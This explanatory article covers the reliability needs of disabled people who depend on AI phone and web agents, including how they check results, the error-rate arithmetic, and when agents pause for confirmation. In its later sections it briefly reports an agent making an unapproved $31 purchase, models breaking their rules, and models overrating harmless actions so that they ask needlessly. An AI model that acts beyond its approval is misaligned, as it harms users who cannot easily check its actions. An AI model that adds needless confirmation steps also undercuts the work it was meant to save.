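The user can also question the agent. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants liked to ask an AI tool whether a shirt was really red, and the tool would change its answer to maroon. This is an easy way to uncover doubt, but a changed answer proves only that at least one of the two answers was wrong. A model may also repeat its mistake just as confidently.

Some participants in the spreadsheet study asked the model for its code or reasoning, or started a fresh chat so that its earlier answer wouldn't influence the next one. Ten of the 12 felt more confident after hearing the reasoning, although screen readers often skipped the control that revealed it. But feeling confident didn't mean the answer was right, and one participant admitted to accepting answers from an accessible, reputable tool even when the data was wrong.

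### Checking the app with a screen reader

A better check is to open the app and inspect the result. In the pharmacy app, the woman could use TalkBack to go to her order history and listen for the drug, the strength and the address. Because the history comes from the pharmacy's own records, it would reveal whether the order was wrong or had never been placed. This check also takes much less work than placing the order by hand, if she can find the page.

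People already use this kind of independent evidence. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants scans the barcode on a tin before asking AI what is in it, and believes the description only if the two agree. Another takes three or four photographs from different angles and trusts an answer that stays the same. The researchers note that users can't check an agent's decision by photographing it repeatedly. But a confirmation email, an order number or a message from the bank can serve the same purpose as the barcode, because it doesn't come from the agent.

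The method works least well on the screens where people most need an agent. If the woman turned to the agent because her screen reader couldn't read the basket properly, the screen reader won't help her check it either. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research by disabled people who found that the original material, the AI's output or the means of checking it was often inaccessible. *More Than Just Access* (2026), an interview study with blind and low-vision people, observes that AI is least trustworthy when there is nothing to check it against, which is often why people turned to it.

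Checking an agent's work takes effort even in an accessible app. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind people described testing an AI tool's technical advice by trying a step, waiting for the screen reader to respond and then going back to check that nothing else had changed. Checks that take a sighted person seconds could take them minutes. Checking is similarly slow for switch users, who have to scan their way to the order history.

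Background knowledge makes checking much easier. A woman who has taken 5 mg tablets for years will immediately recognise "10 mg" as wrong, but someone ordering the drug for the first time might not.

However, an order history shows only what the agent bought, not the options it didn't mention, such as the free delivery or the other flavours of sparkling water. To learn about those, the user would have to go back through the shop's pages and do much of the task themselves. Omissions are therefore much easier to prevent, by telling the user about the options before the agent chooses, than to detect afterwards.

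### Why two models can make the same mistake

Many blind people check one AI tool against another. Nine of the 12 spreadsheet users did so, and Morae has a similar check built in. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but after a task the user can ask for a visual check by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Using a different model is sensible because, as *Vibe Visualizing* warns, an AI that evaluates its own work may repeat the same faulty reasoning.

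When two tools give conflicting answers, the user at least knows that something may be wrong. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) found that showing blind and low-vision people how several models' descriptions differed made them more sceptical. But users can't tell from the disagreement alone which tool to believe. Participants in *Misfitting With AI* (2024) sometimes got conflicting answers from two apps and had no way to find out which was right.

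Agreement between models can be more misleading. Perera and colleagues saw participants gain false confidence when models agreed on a wrong answer. Even models from different companies can make the same mistake, because they may have learned from similar data and share weaknesses, such as difficulty reading small print in a picture. They may also use the same faulty evidence. If a notice about a delay lies below the edge of the screenshot, neither model can take it into account. And if the checker receives the agent's own summary of the task, it may accept a mistake in that summary.

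Suppose an agent gets ten in every 100 orders wrong, and a second model judges each order correctly nine times out of ten. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second model approves 81 of the 90 correct orders and one of the ten wrong ones, so only one in 82 approved orders is wrong.

If the checker instead misreads the screen in the same way as the agent on five of the ten wrong orders, and catches nine-tenths of the others, it approves 5.5 wrong orders on average. About one approved order in 16 is then wrong, which is better than one in ten but about five times the rate the user might expect from two separate models. In either case, the checker also raises a false alarm about nine correct orders, and a blind user has to investigate each one.

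Giving the checker different evidence may therefore help more than choosing a different model. *Vibe Visualizing* recommends showing a chart next to totals the software calculates directly from the original data, so that any mismatch stands out. A phone agent could similarly compare the user's request with the pharmacy's confirmation email instead of another screenshot of the basket.

### Asking a sighted person

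Many people still ask someone who can see to help with important tasks. Eleven of the 12 spreadsheet users said they would ask a sighted person to check visual work. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind people preferred sighted confirmation or several AI tools for things like medication labels and medical reports. A sighted helper doesn't share a model's weaknesses, and might also notice the free delivery on the page.

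One drawback is that the user again depends on someone else, which the agent was supposed to make less necessary. Another is the loss of privacy. Hanuschock and Silverman asked people who used AI to describe images how they would rather have sensitive information read to them. If the AI tool didn't save or share the images, 60% would choose it over a human reader, but only 17% of disabled users would if it shared them with a technology company. A second AI service that checks the pharmacy order may learn which medicines the woman takes, just as a neighbour would.

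Timing also limits what a helper can do. One participant in Sakib and colleagues' study calls a human volunteer when AI gives odd answers about a document or money. This works when the AI has only described something. If an agent has already sent a message or confirmed a payment, the volunteer can tell the user what went wrong but may be unable to reverse it.

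## How reliable an agent must be when a person depends on it

The same error rate can be a nuisance to one person and a serious problem for another. If an agent fails to reorder a sighted man's tablets, he can quickly order them himself in the pharmacy app. The woman who takes amlodipine may have no other way to get hers that day. If so, she depends on the agent, meaning she uses it for a task that has no practical fallback. A fallback is another way to complete the task when the agent fails or is unavailable.

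### Dependence, frequent use and trust

People can use an agent often without depending on it. A man who has an agent order his lunch every day, but could tap through the menu himself, loses little when it breaks. A woman who uses an agent once a year, to renew a disability benefit through a form her screen reader can't handle, might depend on it completely. Surveys of how often disabled people use AI therefore can't show how many depend on it.

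*The Escalator Problem* (2025), a paper about AI models that fail to perceive certain kinds of motion, distinguishes trust, a general belief in a system's competence and integrity, from reliance, the decision to depend on it in a particular situation. Someone without a fallback has little choice about relying on an agent. For example, she may stop trusting it after it orders the wrong tablets and still have to use it next month.

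Dependence in this sense is also different from emotional attachment. *Who's in Charge?* examined 3,850 conversations in which people relied moderately or severely on AI, and found compulsive use and distress about message limits. People can feel that distress even when they have other ways to get help, and someone with no fallback may not feel any until the agent goes down.

Depending on a tool can be worthwhile. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher, developed neuropathy in her hands in 2015, just before starting a PhD, and typing became too painful. She taught herself to program by voice and heavily customised the dictation system Talon. She told the Harvard Gazette that she relies on it completely and would have no career without AI speech-to-text.

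A fallback is practical only if it works in time. A person whose medication runs out next week can reasonably spend twenty minutes ordering more with TalkBack. Relying on a neighbour who is away until Monday won't work if the medication runs out on Saturday.

### Calculating an acceptable error rate

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a share *e* of its tasks, the user notices a mistake with probability *d*, and a mistake that goes unnoticed costs her *L*. The chance of an unnoticed mistake is *e* multiplied by 1 − *d*, so the expected unnoticed loss per task is

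e(1 − d)L

Here are some invented values, with a loss of $100 for each unnoticed mistake.

| User | Error rate | Chance of noticing | Expected unnoticed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can easily check the result | 5% | 90% | $0.50 |
| Cannot easily check the result | 5% | 30% | $3.50 |
| Cannot easily check, but has a better agent | 0.7% | 30% | $0.50 |

The second user misses 70% of mistakes instead of 10%, so to be equally well protected she needs an agent that makes one-seventh as many. A success rate of 95% would have to rise to about 99.3%. The assumption that she catches only 30% of mistakes is pessimistic, but perhaps not extremely so, since the blind spreadsheet users in the study by Perera and colleagues missed about half of the visual errors even though they checked.

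Developers can also help by making mistakes easier to notice. If a spoken summary of the pharmacy's own order record raised her chance of noticing a mistake from 30% to 60%, she would have the same protection at an error rate of 1.25%.

The formula leaves out mistakes that the user does notice, and those are where dependence matters most. If a noticed mistake costs *F*, the expected loss becomes

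e[(1 − d)L + dF]

For a sighted man who can fix the order himself, *F* might be $2, and his expected loss is $0.59. A man who uses a switch may also notice 90% of mistakes, but if he has no other way to place the order, *F* might be $80 and his expected loss $4.10. A blind woman who notices 30% of mistakes and has an *F* of $40 would have the same expected loss as him. A clearer report would help her a great deal but would help him little, because he needs another way to order.

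An average can also obscure a rare but severe loss. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $35,000 has the same expected cost as the second row of the table, but few people would consider them equivalent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a good average would obscure the harm from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

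The formula also ignores the time that checking takes. If the agent improves, the user may check less, so *d* may fall along with *e*. Noticing a mistake after the pharmacy has dispatched the tablets helps much less than noticing it before.

### Whether better models will be enough

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that more capable models alone will not solve these problems. They want developers to aim for "accessibility alignment", which means fitting an agent's goals, behaviour and tests to the abilities and circumstances of blind and visually impaired people. They base their argument on 778 examples of tasks that blind people need help with, collected from 417 publications from 2012 to 2025.

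| Type of task | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility and safety | Avoiding obstacles, planning a route | 253 |
| Reading | Documents, charts, web pages and apps | 293 |
| Objects and daily tasks | Identifying a tin, working a microwave | 91 |
| Questions about surroundings | Finding an exit, understanding a scene | 141 |

They identify four "stressors" that these tasks create for an agent's user. The first two, which correspond to terms in the formula, are that the user often can't verify what the agent tells her and that errors can have very serious consequences. The third is cognitive burden, since she may have to listen to the agent while attending to a street or a screen reader. The fourth is that the agent may expose private information.

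Their remedy is a three-phase design process. Before building the agent, developers write down what it may do, what counts as success, how it communicates and which signs of doubt should make it stop or seek more information. They also set rules for private data and for how much the agent may do alone. Before release, they test the agent on the failures they consider unacceptable and enforce its limits in software instead of leaving them to the model's judgement. After release, they record near misses and corrections, repeat the tests before each update, and restore the previous version if an update makes the agent less safe.

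One of their examples is a tool that reads medicine labels. Developers would score it on whether it gets the dose, frequency and warnings right, and whether it declines to answer when it can't read them, rather than on how many words it reads correctly. The same idea suits the pharmacy app. An agent that gets 19 of an order's 20 details right scores 95%, but the order is still wrong if the missed detail is the tablet strength.

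The process is sensible, but there is little evidence for the claim about better models. Hu and colleagues didn't test any models. Their 778 examples show what kinds of help researchers have studied, but they can't show whether a stronger model would still fail at those tasks. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that published research may underrepresent what blind people do in daily life.

Much of the collection also has little to do with phone agents. About a third of the examples concern moving through physical space, where a wrong instruction at a crossing can kill someone within seconds. Only 100 of the 778 examples involve web pages, emails, PDFs or apps. A phone agent can usually wait, and many of its mistakes are reversible, so it needs less caution when it changes the volume than when it pays for medicine.

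A better model that cut the error rate from 5% to 0.7% would remove six-sevenths of the expected unnoticed loss, even if the user noticed only the same share of mistakes as before. Agents' success rates on phone tasks have already risen a lot. But if two people use the same agent, the one who misses 70% of mistakes loses seven times as much as the one who misses 10%. A better model reduces both losses but leaves their ratio unchanged, unless it also makes its mistakes easier to notice.

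Rabanser and colleagues tested more directly whether reliability improves with capability. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One set involved web research and files, and the other simulated customer service, with refunds and booking changes. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, introduced technical faults and asked the models how confident they were.

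Overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But they were hardly more consistent from one attempt to the next, and some still did worse when the researchers rephrased a request. In the customer service tasks, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

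The woman needs the agent to report lower confidence in the orders it got wrong, so that she knows which ones to check. Calibration alone would not help her much, because an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten could report 90% confidence after every order and be perfectly calibrated. Newer models generally improved at giving their failures lower confidence than their successes in customer service, but not in web research.

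These results support the claim that greater capability doesn't guarantee every kind of reliability a dependent user needs, which is weaker than what Hu and colleagues claim. They don't show that progress has stopped. Newer models have since appeared, and neither set of tasks involved phones or disabled people. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and safety improved because developers deliberately trained for them, which suggests that developers could make similar progress on the other measures by training for those too.

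### Compared with a helper, or with nothing

Requiring a 99.3% success rate could harm people who have nothing better if it kept a useful agent from them. Disabled people already depend on neighbours, relatives and volunteers, who misread things, forget, and aren't always available.

Some evidence favours human help. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, Hanuschock and Silverman found that 64% of people who used AI captions thought human captions were better, while 14% preferred AI captions. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* reports that contributors to accessibility forums often gave blind users exact keystrokes, while AI tools told users to click "the green button" even after they said they were blind. However, SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) describes interviews with 19 blind people who valued AI image descriptions as more thorough than those sighted helpers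 usually offered.

None of this measures how often helpers make mistakes when operating someone's phone, and nobody appears to have compared helpers with agents on the same tasks. Availability matters as well as accuracy. Suppose a neighbour is free in time for 80 of 100 orders and gets 2% of those wrong, while an agent is available for 99 and gets 5% of those wrong.

| | Correct orders | Wrong orders | Orders not placed in time |
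|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 78.4 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Agent | 94.05 | 4.95 | 1 |

With these invented numbers, the agent places nearly 16 more correct orders but also makes about three times as many mistakes. It is the better choice unless a wrong order does almost six times as much harm as a late one. A wrong grocery order probably doesn't do that much harm, but a wrong drug order might if a double dose is dangerous and a day's delay is harmless.

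If the woman has no neighbour to ask, she has more reason to use the agent. With a 5% error rate, it is worth using unless a wrong order does more than 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good. People who most need a reliable agent therefore have the most reason to put up with errors, so a developer can't take their continued use as proof that the agent is good enough.

Volunteer services are another option. According to SmarterArticles, the app Be My Eyes passed one million blind and low-vision users and ten million volunteers in March. It has offered AI descriptions since 2023 but still lets users reach a sighted person by live video. A volunteer can read out the screen of an inaccessible app, but the user still has to operate that app and let a stranger see its contents.

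### The right to take risks

A disabled person may prefer the agent even if a helper would be safer. Disability advocates call the freedom to make that choice the "dignity of risk". *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of Risk* (Tanis and Lewis, 2020) applies the idea to AI and people with cognitive disabilities. It describes the dignity of risk as a right to weigh risks and benefits for oneself, and to accept some risk in order to learn and grow.

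The idea is a response to a long history of overprotection. Piper (2025) writes in *Risk as a Right* that caregivers and guardians have often denied disabled people the chance to take risks and learn from the consequences. A United Nations committee likewise affirms their right to take risks and make mistakes (UN News, *Respect right of persons with disabilities to make their own choices*, 2014). Committee member Theresia Degener says this applies "no matter how much support they need".

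Disabled users should not be locked out of features that everyone else can use. If a sighted customer may let an agent buy groceries without supervision, a blind customer should be able to as well. Requiring a caregiver's approval whenever TalkBack is on would be insulting and would give the caregiver a record of everything the user bought.

But the argument is much stronger for risks people know about. Someone who has never heard how often an agent makes mistakes hasn't really chosen to accept them. She also can't learn from a failure she never finds out about. Her right to take a chance doesn't excuse a company that could have fixed the fault cheaply.

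### Who should set the threshold

The user usually knows best how much a mistake would harm her and what alternatives she has. She may know, for example, that she has a week's supply of tablets left, or that a message to her sister matters less than one to her landlord. A single reliability threshold for all disabled people would ignore these differences and probably be too strict for most everyday tasks.

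However, she can't work out the error rate from her own experience. To be 95% confident that an agent makes mistakes in fewer than 0.7% of orders, she would need to see about 420 orders in a row without an error. At one order a month, that would take 35 years, and she would have to notice every mistake. A single run of a 116-task benchmark is also too small to establish such a low rate.

Developers can run tests on that scale, and they or independent testers could publish the results for different tasks and assistive technologies. One caption user in Hanuschock and Silverman's report similarly proposed holding public accuracy tests for different kinds of speech and disqualifying products that don't work equally well for everyone.

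Other industries set minimum reliability standards instead of leaving the matter to customers. As Rabanser and colleagues note, American aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent adding milk to a basket doesn't need to be that reliable, but the limits for phone agents should also be stricter where errors would do more harm. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without a person reviewing their work. An agent used by a blind person may be closer to that situation than its developer assumes, because the user is nominally in charge but can't see what the agent is doing.

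Regulators or independent testers could reasonably set a minimum standard for hidden errors in actions such as payments and medicine orders, and leave users to decide everything above it. Users could then let the agent work freely on low-stakes tasks and not use it for others. Disabled people should help set the standard, because a committee without them could easily underestimate how much harm a mistake does or how much people lose by having no agent.

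### Outages, updates and discontinued products

An agent is unreliable if it isn't available when someone needs it, even if it never makes a mistake. One that is available 99% of the time is down for about seven hours a month. An outage hardly matters for an order that can wait until tomorrow, but it could strand someone who needs the agent to book a taxi home. An agent can also lose access to particular apps, as ByteDance's did when other companies blocked it.

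Stopping halfway can be worse than not starting. Science Friday reports that Barbara Campbell had a retinal implant that gave her a crude form of vision. After four years, it beeped and shut down as she was about to go down the stairs in a New York subway station. A phone agent that stops halfway through a payment is much less dangerous, but it can also leave the user stuck. It should at least tell her what it has already done.

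Campbell's implant was an Argus II, made by Second Sight. According to Fierce Biotech, more than 350 people had received the device when the company began phasing it out in 2019, and repairs and upgrades later became unavailable. A phone agent is far easier to replace than an eye implant, but its users may also depend on a company's decision to keep supporting it.

Soundscape, a free Microsoft app, is a closer comparison. It announced the names of nearby places through headphones as blind people walked past them. In December 2022, Microsoft told users that it would stop offering the app for download on January 3 and that installed copies would work until August 30, 2023. Chantelle Smith reports that NCBI, an Irish sight-loss charity, complained to Microsoft about the decision, saying the app had given people the confidence to get around independently.

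The eight months' notice gave others time to respond, and Microsoft released the code for anyone to use. At first it was unclear who would run the servers, but three groups eventually picked the project up, according to steinbro's *Audio annotations for the real world*. A discontinued phone agent would be harder to revive, because its code is little use without a language model, somebody to pay for running it and permission to control the phone. Users would therefore have even more need of long notice and a way to take their saved instructions and preferences elsewhere.

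Updates can cause problems even when a tool remains available. Apple World Today's *New report says Apple's Liquid User interface has a negative affect* (2026) covers a survey by AppleVis, a community for blind and low-vision Apple users, in which satisfaction with VoiceOver on iPhones and iPads in 2025 was the lowest since the survey began in 2022. The survey measured opinions, so it can't establish that the new interface was the cause, but it suggests that even a mature accessibility tool can get worse for its users.

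A change to an agent's model can also leave its users checking for the wrong mistakes. Over several months, the woman may learn that her agent handles prescriptions well but gets delivery addresses wrong, so she checks only the addresses. If an update fixes the addresses but introduces mistakes in the tablets' strength, she won't catch them, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes overall. *The Escalator Problem* warns that unpredictable errors force people to be constantly on guard.

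Screen readers also make mistakes, but SmarterArticles points out that they tend to repeat the same ones, and that the user can go through the original text letter by letter. An agent can't be that predictable, but its developer can tell users in advance when the model will change and which tasks the change will affect. Letting users keep the old version for a while would also help. These measures could matter most to people who type slowly or use symbols, because they may have saved a phrase that works and would find it hard work to write another.

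### Keeping another way to do the task

A manual route requires an app, website or phone line that works without the agent, and a person who can use it. Either can be lost while the agent is working well. A pharmacy might redesign its app so that TalkBack can't reach the basket, and someone who always uses an agent would not find out until the agent failed. Their skills might also fade, although nobody appears to have measured how quickly this happens with phone agents.

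Blind participants in *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) raised similar concerns about walking outdoors. They said that neither AI nor human helpers could replace what they had learned about getting around with a cane or guide dog. One said of an AI tool that "it's not a replacement for our mobility skills or just any skills in general". Forgetting how to use a pharmacy app is less dangerous than forgetting how to cross a road, but the remedy is similar. The woman could place one order in every six herself, while she still has plenty of tablets, to check that the app works and that she remembers how to use it.

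Practice won't help everyone. A person with advancing ALS may lose the movement the manual route requires, and a person with dementia may be unable to relearn the steps. They need a fallback that doesn't rely on their skill, such as a relative or a pharmacist who answers the phone. If a pharmacy closes its phone line because most customers now have agents, these people are left dependent on a product the pharmacy doesn't control.

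## When an agent should stop and ask

A user who notices a mistake in time can still cancel a pharmacy order, but she can't take back a message that somebody has read, so the agent has to check with her before some actions. Choosing when to ask is difficult because every question takes time, and the people with the most to lose from a mistake often take the longest to answer.

### Four ways to involve the user

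| Method | What the agent does | In the pharmacy app |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Asks a question because the request leaves a choice open | "Do you want the 5 mg or the 10 mg tablets?" |
| Confirmation | Gets approval for a specific action before taking it | "Shall I order one box of 5 mg tablets for $14?" |
| Notification | Tells the user something without waiting for an answer | "The tablets are in your basket." |
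| Handing back control | Stops so that the user can do a step herself | "Please enter your password." |

According to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT*, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent narrates what it does, asks for more details, requests permission before consequential actions and lets the user take over its browser.

These methods can't replace one another. When the woman who takes amlodipine chooses the 5 mg tablets, she hasn't agreed to pay for express delivery. If she approves an order without hearing that there are two strengths, her approval doesn't show which one she wants.

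Handing back control may be safest for a sighted person, but it can leave a disabled person stuck. OpenAI advises people to take over to enter passwords or other sensitive information. In their field study, Peng and colleagues also instructed the agent to leave CAPTCHAs to the user. These puzzles, which are meant to prove that a visitor is human, often rely on pictures, so the agent would be handing a blind person one of the steps she is least able to do.

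An agent can stop only if its developers give it a way to, and some phone benchmarks now provide one. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) includes an action for asking the user to clarify. The version of MobileSafetyBench in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) has separate actions for refusing a request and for asking for consent.

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) argues that on a real phone, making a decision the user should have confirmed is usually worse than pausing to ask. In MobileGUI-VBench, a test the report describes, close to 40% of the requests require the agent to interact with its user. The report also says that a benchmark needs some requests involving money, private data or irreversible changes, because without them a model that carries out every request would score too high.

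### Sorting actions by their consequences

In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) listed the ways an action on a phone can matter. They held workshops with 12 specialists in language models, AI safety and phone interfaces, and asked them to imagine a voice assistant acting for them while their hands and eyes were busy, which is close to a blind user's everyday situation.

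The final list has ten categories, including the action's effects on the user and on other people, whether someone can undo it, what happens if the agent repeats it, and whether the user can verify it. Reversibility was the most complicated. Undoing an action can take one step or several. Some messaging apps let people retract a message for only about two minutes. A customer can cancel an order before it ships but has to return the goods afterwards. Undoing an action can also leave traces, such as a notification on someone else's phone.

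Zhang and colleagues also defined three levels of impact. At the lowest level, people are happy for the agent to act alone. At the middle level, they want to confirm the action or hear a summary first. At the highest level, they want to perform the action themselves. The table below applies these ideas to common phone actions. The last column is a suggestion for an ordinary case.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Effect on others | What the agent should do |
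|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn up the volume | At once | Very low | Usually none | Go ahead |
| Put tablets in the basket | At once | Low until checkout | None | Go ahead and say so |
| Order the tablets | Easily until they ship | Money, possibly health | Little | Ask for confirmation |
| Send a message | For a few minutes in some apps | Varies widely | Direct | Ask for confirmation |
| Share a friend's phone number | Not once someone has seen it | Varies widely | Direct | Ask for confirmation |
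| Delete an account | Perhaps only with the company's help | Potentially high | Varies | Leave it to the user |

A user's disability can affect when an agent should ask first and when it should leave an action to the user. A sighted person who turns off TalkBack by accident can find the setting and turn it back on, but a blind person who doesn't know the shortcut may not be able to. So the agent should ask her before turning it off, even if a developer might consider that action trivial. Leaving account deletion to the user works only if the deletion screen is accessible to her.

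Zhang and colleagues then had 15 people use test accounts in real apps to record actions they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Trained annotators rated 209 of these recordings and put 27% at the lowest level, 49% at the middle and 24% at the highest. Even trained people found reversibility hard to judge, since the first two annotators agreed on it only 56% of the time.

The researchers applied the same ratings to samples from two existing sets of phone tasks. Only 8% of the tasks in one set and 2% in the other reached the middle level or higher. Agents trained and tested on such tasks get little practice in deciding when to ask.

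Five AI models tried to predict the annotators' ratings. The most accurate was a version of GPT-4 that received the categories, some worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. It was right 58% of the time, while always answering "middle level" would have scored 49%. The models often overestimated the impact of harmless actions. GPT-4, for example, put clearing a calculator's empty history at the highest level. Newer models would surely do better, but an agent that makes this mistake will ask for confirmation when it doesn't need to.

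### What OpenAI's agents ask about

OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the safety document for its first browser agent, similarly ranks actions by how much they could harm the user or others and how easy they are to reverse. For a 2025 version of the agent, OpenAI set out three main rules. The model should ask before it finalises a purchase or sends an email. It should refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transactions. On certain websites, including email sites, the user has to supervise it in "Watch Mode".

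Two of these rules work poorly for blind users. A blind user can't supervise an agent by watching the screen, so she would need spoken updates she can follow. The ban on bank transactions also hurts her more if she can't use the banking app with her screen reader.

OpenAI later made its rules more flexible. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) explains that earlier training had built a single confirmation policy into the model. GPT-5.4 instead follows OpenAI's policy for high-risk actions plus a policy that each developer can write. A company that makes an agent for blind people could therefore require a fuller spoken summary before every payment. But two apps running on the same model may now ask for confirmation of different actions, so a user can't assume that a new app will stop where her old one did. OpenAI said the same method could let users set their own rules, but it did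 not offer that option at the time.

A model may also break its rules. AARP says that Operator "went rogue" in February 2025 and spent $31 on a dozen eggs, as Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported. Building the most important stops into the software around the model is safer, because the agent then cannot press "Place order" until the user approves. Leaving the last step to the user also prevents unapproved purchases, as when Google's Gemini filled a cart and stopped before payment, but the user must be able to complete the payment herself.

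### How Morae decides when to pause

If a user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water and three flavours cost the same, rules about purchases and emails don't help an agent detect that the user still has a choice to make. Peng and colleagues designed Morae to look for such choices. Before each step, it reviews the request, the current page and what it has done so far.

1. **Find the critical actions.** These are the actions that apply the user's stated wishes or reveal information she will need. Here, Morae has to search for sparkling water and sort the results by price. If it asked about flavours before sorting, it might offer some that aren't the cheapest.
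2. **Check whether a choice is open.** Morae writes questions for itself, such as whether several products fit the request or whether the user left out a detail. It answers each with "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important". A single "yes" means that there is a choice to make.
3. **Gather details.** If Morae has found three equally cheap drinks but doesn't know their flavours or ratings, it looks for that information before it interrupts her.
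4. **Pause or proceed.** Once it has enough information, Morae pauses and describes the options. If no choice is open, it carries on.

Peng and colleagues write the last three steps with two indicators. *A* is 1 if a choice is open and 0 if not, and *I* is 1 if Morae has enough information for the user to choose and 0 if not. After completing the critical actions, Morae proceeds if *A* = 0, gathers details if *A* = 1 and *I* = 0, and pauses if both are 1.

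When Morae pauses, it creates a small form with labelled headings that work with a screen reader. The form might have radio buttons for the flavours or a text box for a meeting time. If a website has already filled in a default, such as economy class for a flight, Morae tells the user what the default is. The form makes several decisions easier to handle than a single long question would.

### The test on 256 tasks

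Peng and colleagues tested these pauses on 256 tasks from their field study, half of which needed a pause. Each agent attempted every task three times, and a pause counted as correct only if it came at exactly the step the researchers had marked.

Precision is the share of an agent's pauses that are correct, and recall is meant to capture the share of necessary pauses that the agent makes. Morae had a precision of 59.7% and a recall of 69.8%, compared with 58.7% and 59.1% for Operator. Taken at face value, these figures mean that in 100 tasks that need a pause, Morae pauses correctly in about 70, misses about 30, and also makes about 47 wrong pauses.

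The real result is slightly worse, because the recall figure leaves out tasks in which the agent paused too early. The published rates allow a rough estimate of what happened in every 100 tasks of each kind. The last column shows a version of Morae that checked for open choices at every step but didn't plan its critical actions first.

| | Morae | Operator | Morae without planning |
|---|---|---|---|
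| **Per 100 tasks that needed a pause** | | | |
| Paused at the right step | 66 | 51 | 41 |
| Paused too early | 6 | 14 | 29 |
| Paused too late or not at all | 28 | 35 | 30 |
| **Per 100 tasks that needed no pause** | | | |
| Completed without pausing | 45 | 56 | 28 |
| Paused unnecessarily | 38 | 22 | 56 |
| Failed without pausing | 17 | 23 | 16 |

Planning made the biggest difference. Without it, Morae missed about as many necessary pauses but made nearly twice as many wrong ones. Another version, which wrote its questions only once at the start of each task, made only 40.8% of the necessary pauses, presumably because many choices don't appear until the agent has opened the right page.

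Morae caught more open choices than Operator but also interrupted more often when there was nothing to decide. Across both kinds of task, Morae succeeded 55.2% of the time and Operator 53.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

In daily use, an even larger share of Morae's pauses would probably be wrong, because fewer than half of real requests need a pause (nearly a third did in the field study). If one request in three needs a pause and Morae performs as it did in the test, only about 44% of its pauses will be correct.

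These results are for GPT-4o and for websites. Operator is also no longer a separate product, having become part of ChatGPT in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*. Current models would probably judge better when to pause, but they don't necessarily ask more. On a test of health conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 and did worse when information might be missing.

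The test also measured only clarification. An agent could notice every tie between flavours and still pay without approval, so developers need to test confirmation separately.

### What ten blind and low-vision people made of the pauses

In a study by Peng and colleagues, the ten participants got more of the choices they wanted with Morae than with Operator or TaxyAI, the simpler agent Morae is based on. They were given nine tasks on the websites of Target, Google Calendar and Google Docs, such as adding the highest-rated beer to the cart or putting page numbers in a document.

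| | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Average time per task | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Awareness of results, out of seven | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Variety of choices (entropy) | 1.58 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

The measure in the last row would be zero if everyone had ended up with the same option. TaxyAI's low score suggests that people who made the same request mostly got the same option, whatever they might have preferred.

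Tasks took longest with Morae, but more of them succeeded. If the averages include failed attempts, participants spent about 212 seconds per completed task with Morae, 200 with Operator and 193 with TaxyAI. By this measure, Morae's pauses added little time.

The pauses may not be the only reason all ten participants preferred Morae. It ran in their own browsers, made sounds as it worked and announced when it had finished. Operator ran in a remote browser and sent back pictures of it, so participants couldn't check the result with a screen reader. To find out how much the pauses contributed, researchers would have to compare Morae with an otherwise identical agent that never paused.

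One participant wanted Morae to show a confidence level for the options it suggested, so he would know when to explore the page himself. Peng and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no decision about pausing with a score for each step. An agent would then pause at a lower score for a payment than for scrolling, and thresholds could differ between users.

### Asking during a task on a phone

*ReInAgent* (Jia, He and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to phones. It is designed for three situations: the user leaves something out, the app requires a detail that nobody mentioned, or what's on the screen conflicts with the request.

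ReInAgent keeps the details of a task in labelled slots. If someone asks for a taro milk tea for under 14 yuan, the slots might hold the drink, the price limit and the address. It fills in what the request contains and asks the user for the rest before it opens the app. When a new screen requires another choice, such as how sweet the tea should be, it adds a slot and asks about that too. If every suitable tea costs more than 14 yuan, it reports the conflict, asks for a new value and updates its plan. After each action, it checks that the screen still matches the slots.

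On complex tasks with missing or conflicting information, ReInAgent had a 25% higher success rate than Mobile-Agent-v2, an earlier phone agent. The comparison favours ReInAgent because it could ask for information that Mobile-Agent-v2 had to guess. The result is a good reason to let agents ask questions, but it doesn't show that ReInAgent asks at the right times.

Someone who types slowly may prefer to answer every question before the task starts and then leave the agent to work. But at that point the agent hasn't yet checked which teas are in stock or what they cost, so the user has to choose with less information. ReInAgent asks both before and during the task, which seems sensible as long as it doesn't ask at the start about details it could find in the app.

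### When questions do more harm than good

Asking for approval before every tap might make an agent safer, but each extra question reduces the work it saves the user. Approving an order still takes much less work than placing it, so Futurism went too far when it complained, soon after Operator's launch, that confirming even important tasks undermines the point of an agent. Its objection was that the user has to make sure the agent isn't making a mess of them.

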